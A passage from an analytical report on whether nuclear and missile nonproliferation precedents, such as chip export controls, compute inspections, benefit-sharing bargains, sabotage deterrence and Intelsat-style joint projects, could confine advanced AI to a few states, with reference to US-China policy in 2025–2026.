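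Much of the short lag in the table therefore depends on a few companies continuing to release their best models for free. They could stop, and Alibaba has kept the larger version of its Qwen 4 model closed. If the others did the same, people outside those companies would have only the models already published, which nobody can withdraw. China could still train new ones.

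## Could controls modelled on these cases keep advanced AI within a few states?

The case for controlling AI in the way states have tried to control the bomb and the launcher has four premises:

1. Advanced AI needs a scarce input.
2. The states that supply this input will agree to withhold it.
3. Outsiders can check what others do with it.
4. Excluded states will accept the arrangement, or others can make them accept it.

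All four conditions must hold for controls to keep other states out permanently, but a scarce input and cooperative suppliers may be enough to delay them.

The nuclear record supports each premise only in part. No bomb works without fissile material, but fourteen states developed without foreign help centrifuges that could make it. Exporters began to coordinate properly only after India's test in 1974. Inspectors could account for declared uranium but often missed hidden plants. Most states accepted the NPT, but several that badly wanted a bomb stayed out or cheated.

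Proposals for AI follow five main designs:

| Design | Precedent | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Nuclear Suppliers Group, MTCR | Suppliers who cooperate |
| Inspected limits on computing power | IAEA safeguards | Being able to check how others use chips |
| Benefits in return for restraint | Atoms for Peace, NPT | Excluded states wanting what is on offer |
| Threatened sabotage | Mutual assured destruction | Knowing what a rival is building |
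| A shared international project | Baruch Plan, Intelsat | Rivals trusting the terms |

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz found the 43 works in her review by searching academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports, then following up their references. She included only works that were mainly about AI risks or governance, engaged with nuclear history or theory in some depth, and made recommendations. She sorted them by the problem they address: the early development of a new technology, international security, international institutions, or safety rules within one country.

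Her main finding is that much of this work does not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being alike. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and point out that governments once seriously discussed plans that would now sound extreme. At first they often took their precedents from the 1940s, when nobody knew how nuclear technology would develop, but more recently they have tended to use the NPT, the IAEA and arms control treaties.

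This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it is not evidence that a nuclear-style policy would work for AI. Hatz also excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case. That probably kept some critics out of the 43 works, though she answers several of them separately.

Critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons object that AI has no clear line between civilian and military use, that anyone can copy software, and that private companies lead its development. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich replies that the line between civilian and military nuclear technology was not clear either. She says that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay, and that governments adopted the rules they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. India's 1974 nuclear test, which India called peaceful, supports her.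 But once governments had agreed on a line, inspectors could measure a plant's enrichment against it. Negotiators could draw a line for AI at a certain amount of computing power used in training, but the same amount produces a better model every year.

The critics' strongest objection is that AI can be copied, and neither Röhrlich nor Hatz answers it adequately. The objection about private companies is weaker, because governments already license what private rocket companies export and could license AI companies' exports too.

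### Withholding the chips

Advanced chips are scarce today because few companies can make them. Uranium ore was also scarce at the end of the Second World War, when, according to Ord, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. But low-grade ore is too plentiful for such control to last, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

In October 2022, the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. According to CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supported the ban. Chip suppliers therefore cooperated sooner than nuclear exporters, who had sold several sensitive plants before they organised.

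American policy has since wavered. In April 2025 the government halted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the existing limits, and three months later it let them resume (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It has also licensed some sales of the more powerful H200. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed people, reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve these sales faster.

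On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not import. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that would give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The same limit applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

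A rough calculation shows what the limit still allows. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed. Using Epoch AI's estimates of what each model took to train, 750 chips would need:

| Model | Released | Training time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | About 4½ months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A little over 2 years |
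| Grok 4 | July 2025 | More than 50 years |

A Chinese company could therefore still rent, without a licence, enough chips to train a model that would have been strong two years ago, but not a leading one. The limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones, so the company could also try to combine chips from several sites. According to CyberScoop, an American company, Together, trained a model on assorted chips joined by slow internet connections as early as 2022. That model was small, and training a leading one this way would be much harder.

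The rule is also meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Sellers and data centres must find out who really owns their customers. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China through intermediaries, so checking only the buyer's name may not be enough.

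How much this restricts China depends largely on how many licences Washington grants. On the day of the new rule, President Trump said selling chips below the most advanced level was "a good thing, not a bad thing". A few days later his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

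### Have the controls held China back?

Four years of controls have not excluded China from advanced AI. It is still one of the two states that can train models close to the best, and its leading open-weight models were only months behind in 2026.

Chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI development. Z.ai reportedly postponed releases when the rules on renting chips became stricter, which it would have had no reason to do if chips were plentiful. But we cannot observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. Some of their lag behind American models could have other causes, such as Chinese developers having less money to spend, and learning from American models may have shortened it. The latest rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

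The history of launchers suggests that controls can also push other states to develop the technology themselves. American conditions on satellite launches helped persuade European governments to pay for Ariane, and India developed its own cryogenic engine after Russia withdrew from a sale of the technology. China has at least as strong a reason to develop its own chips, and each reversal in American policy makes it riskier for Chinese companies to depend on Nvidia. Controls that delay China for a few years could leave the United States with less influence afterwards, because China would no longer need American licences once it made its own chips.

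### Checking what the chips do

An agreed limit on AI would require inspectors in China, which export controls do not. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a fixed amount of computing. Chips would contain tamper-proof limits, a worldwide register would record where each chip went, and governments would license buyers and could cap production. One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, but the paper acknowledges that some of these measures, particularly the changes to hardware, are not ready.

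The proposals published in 2024 and 2025 suggest that outsiders could check some things much better than others:

| What an inspector would want to know | How well outsiders could find out |
|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Well, from satellite pictures |
| How many advanced chips a country has | Partly, from sales records, which miss smuggled chips |
| How much computing a training run used | Only with the operator's records or special hardware that is not ready |
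| What the computing was for | Only with close access to code and staff |
| Whether someone has copied a model's weights | Hardly at all |

In a more hopeful paper reviewed by Hatz, Baker studies nuclear arms control and thinks that checking compliance with AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear ones. He recommends focusing on chips and starting to develop the methods now. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Counting chips also does not help control a model that someone has already trained and released.

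Inspectors would also have little time to catch a banned training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible ceiling for a run, and 10²⁰ operations a second as the capacity at which a data centre might need scrutiny. A data centre of that capacity, with roughly 100,000 H100s, could reach the ceiling in 28 hours at full speed, or in about three days at a realistic speed. Monthly inspections would therefore be too infrequent. Monitoring would need to be closer to that of the START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which each side kept inspectors at certain sites day and night to check every vehicle big enough to carry a missile.

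The limit would also have to keep falling. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would have stopped GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3, which is later and better. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly. Each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection, including many that only do ordinary business, and governments resist inspections more the further they reach into the economy.

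Without good checks, a state can break a treaty in secret. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five international agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union breached the convention with a weapons programme that stayed secret until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a plan for verifying compliance, partly to protect its companies' secrets. AI companies would probably raise the same objection, since a rival who saw their code could copy it.

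Even a reliable inspectorate would have trouble enforcing a limit. Many proposals call for an "IAEA for AI", but the IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. An agency with the same powers could put pressure on small states, but it could put little on the United States and China, which train the most advanced models.

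### Benefits in return for restraint

A state that gains from keeping its promise may need little monitoring. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that nuclear powers share civilian technology. The proposal led to the IAEA and later to the NPT's bargain. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz summarises, would work similarly. Participating states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together deny chips and other essential inputs to states that did not join.

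The bargain did attract states in the nuclear case. Robichaud told CyberScoop that most states are enthusiastic about the IAEA because it helps them with things like radiotherapy and power stations. But he doubted that AI needs an agency to spread its benefits, since companies seemed likely to do so anyway. There is more reason for that doubt now than in 2023, because a government can download a good model without promising anything in return.

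Chips and data centres would be a better offer than models. A poor country can download a model but may not be able to afford the hardware to run it for millions of people. Cheap computing power could persuade such a country not to train advanced models, but it probably would not have trained them anyway. China already trains models close to the best, so it would need a much larger inducement to stop.

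Sharing technology can also help a programme the supplier didn't intend to support. India used civilian nuclear supplies for its 1974 nuclear explosion. Chips are even harder to reserve for peaceful work, because the same chips can run a hospital's records system or train a model to attack the hospital. A supplier that kept the chips at home and rented out computing power could at least cut off a customer who broke the rules.

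Any such arrangement would divide states into those that may train advanced AI and those that may not. Critics of the NPT object to the same kind of division. Hatz describes another proposal, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that tries to soften this division between states. Their "NPT+" would allow advanced AI to spread to a limited extent, set rules on its use, and give everyone else a share of the benefits.

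### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, do not expect promises to restrain the leading powers. They argue that armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that a halt would ban, and that without verification each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret.

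*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes relying on the threat of sabotage. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If one state seemed close to building it, rivals would have reason to disable the project, because they would be in danger whether that state controlled the AI or lost control of it. Knowing this, no state would try to build it alone. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares attack because the other would retaliate.

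The sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering with a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling. Bombing would be a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not easily protect its data centres by building them underground. Construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

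Sabotage has slowed nuclear programmes, as the Stuxnet virus did in Iran. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness, because a state knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, whereas a state threatening sabotage would have to judge from outside how close a rival was to a danger point that nobody has defined. If it acted too early, it could start a war over an ordinary commercial project, and if it waited too long, the threat would be worthless. Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate when Israel or the United States bombed their nuclear sites, but both the United States and China have them.

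Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these dangers. They want governments to say in advance how they would respond, to build data centres far from cities, and to open them to some inspection so that rivals can tell a threatening project from a harmless one. They suggest that AI systems could inspect code and report only whether it broke the rules, which they admit is speculative. They doubt treaties because verification is lacking, but their own plan still needs much of that verification.

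The threat of sabotage is meant to stop any one leading state from dominating the rest, not to keep AI within a few states, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the stand-off to last for decades. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, they rely on more familiar measures, such as tracking chips, guarding model weights and making models refuse dangerous requests. This narrower aim is more realistic than excluding a large industrial country, but these measures cannot contain the many capable models whose weights are already published.

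### The Baruch Plan and Intelsat

Rivals might have less reason to race or sabotage one another if they developed advanced AI together. The United States proposed something like this for nuclear technology in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work.

In Hatz's summary of their history, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure to growing hostility between the superpowers, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress the Soviet belief that the plan would preserve American dominance. That belief was reasonable, because in 1946 only the United States had built a bomb, and its scientists would have kept that experience under any treaty.

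Intelsat, the international satellite organisation of the 1960s, is the opposite example. The United States was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built a worldwide system alone. According to Forethought, the United States chose to share the project because it wanted a quick success in the Space Race and influence in developing countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get.

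The United States had most of the votes in Intelsat, but important decisions needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent. Members received a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969 and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, while the Soviet Union's competing system stayed small.

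Intelsat's near-monopoly did not last. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40 percent and accepted that members might set up separate systems. National systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, followed by regional systems and then undersea cables. Its members had privatised it by 2001.

Intelsat also asked less of its members than the Baruch Plan did. Members bought a share in a useful service without having to give up a weapon, and the main rival of the United States was not a member. A project to control advanced AI would have to ask states, as the Baruch Plan did, to stop developing something they consider vital to their security.

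Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes adapting the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. Other states that made the same promise would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of the profits, while states that refused would lose all trade related to AI.

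The author describes the plan as tentative and probably wrong in many details. It includes some serious limits on American power. For example, half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have a switch to shut down all the data centres.

However, the plan has much the same problem as the Baruch Plan. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent, together just over the two thirds needed for major decisions. China could join, but not as a founder, so it could never block a decision on which the founders agreed. It would have to stop training its own best models in return for a minority share in a project its main rival controlled. European governments accepted similar terms in 1964 because they had no satellites of their own, whereas China already has its own advanced AI.

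### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the United States and China have mainly agreed to talk. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

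Before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency said only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together against security risks and keep AI under human control.

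None of this obliges either country to limit the AI it trains or to admit inspectors, and reports up to late November 2026 mention no binding agreement that does. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop in 2023 that major powers had never agreed to limit a technology they considered very important for their security and could not replace with another. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is perhaps the closest to an exception, but neither superpower had a defence that could have stopped a large attack.

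The United States and China may find it easier to agree to keep dangerous AI from others than to accept limits on themselves. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in stopping further spread. The United States and China could likewise both have an interest in keeping the best hacking tools from criminals, for example. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so the Chinese government would have to restrict an important part of its AI industry, and the United States would have to offer something in return.

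### How much time could control buy?

If controls only delay the spread of advanced AI, their value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with it. One suggestion is for a leading developer to first build more powerful AI, then use its lead to make the AI safe shortly before it reaches general intelligence. Ord thinks the history of the atomic bomb counts against this plan, because wartime secrecy gave so little protection.

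Some ideas spread without a leak because several scientists reached them independently. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret. Only one other person is known to have had the idea in the next five years. But when the discovery of fission became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each worked it out within about a week. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. Secrecy could also give information away. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of leading physicists had started to disappear from the journals, and realised that the United States must be working on a bomb.

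Ord estimates that even with wartime security, key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. A developer that left safety work until the last moment would therefore have almost no time to do it. Ord guesses that spying will continue to work well for those who use it, though he accepts some force in the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, with help from many communist sympathisers in the West.

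His argument is stronger for ideas than for the finished technology. The Soviet Union took almost eight years to get from its first stolen British research to a bomb, because it also needed uranium, reactors and a government willing to pay for them. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, so withholding chips could preserve a lead that secrecy alone would not, unless a rival stole a trained model's weights and didn't need to train its own.

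Chip controls can keep a country's AI behind the leaders' for as long as the controls work, but the country will still reach any fixed level of ability before long, because doing so takes less computing power every year. The controls may therefore help a government keep its armed forces' AI ahead of a rival's for some time. They can only delay the spread of a particular ability, such as hacking, though companies and hospitals could use the delay to repair their systems.

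Some delays to missile programmes became permanent because later governments lost interest, as with Argentina's Condor. Governments are less likely to lose interest in AI, because they will still need it for their economies even if their military rivalries fade.
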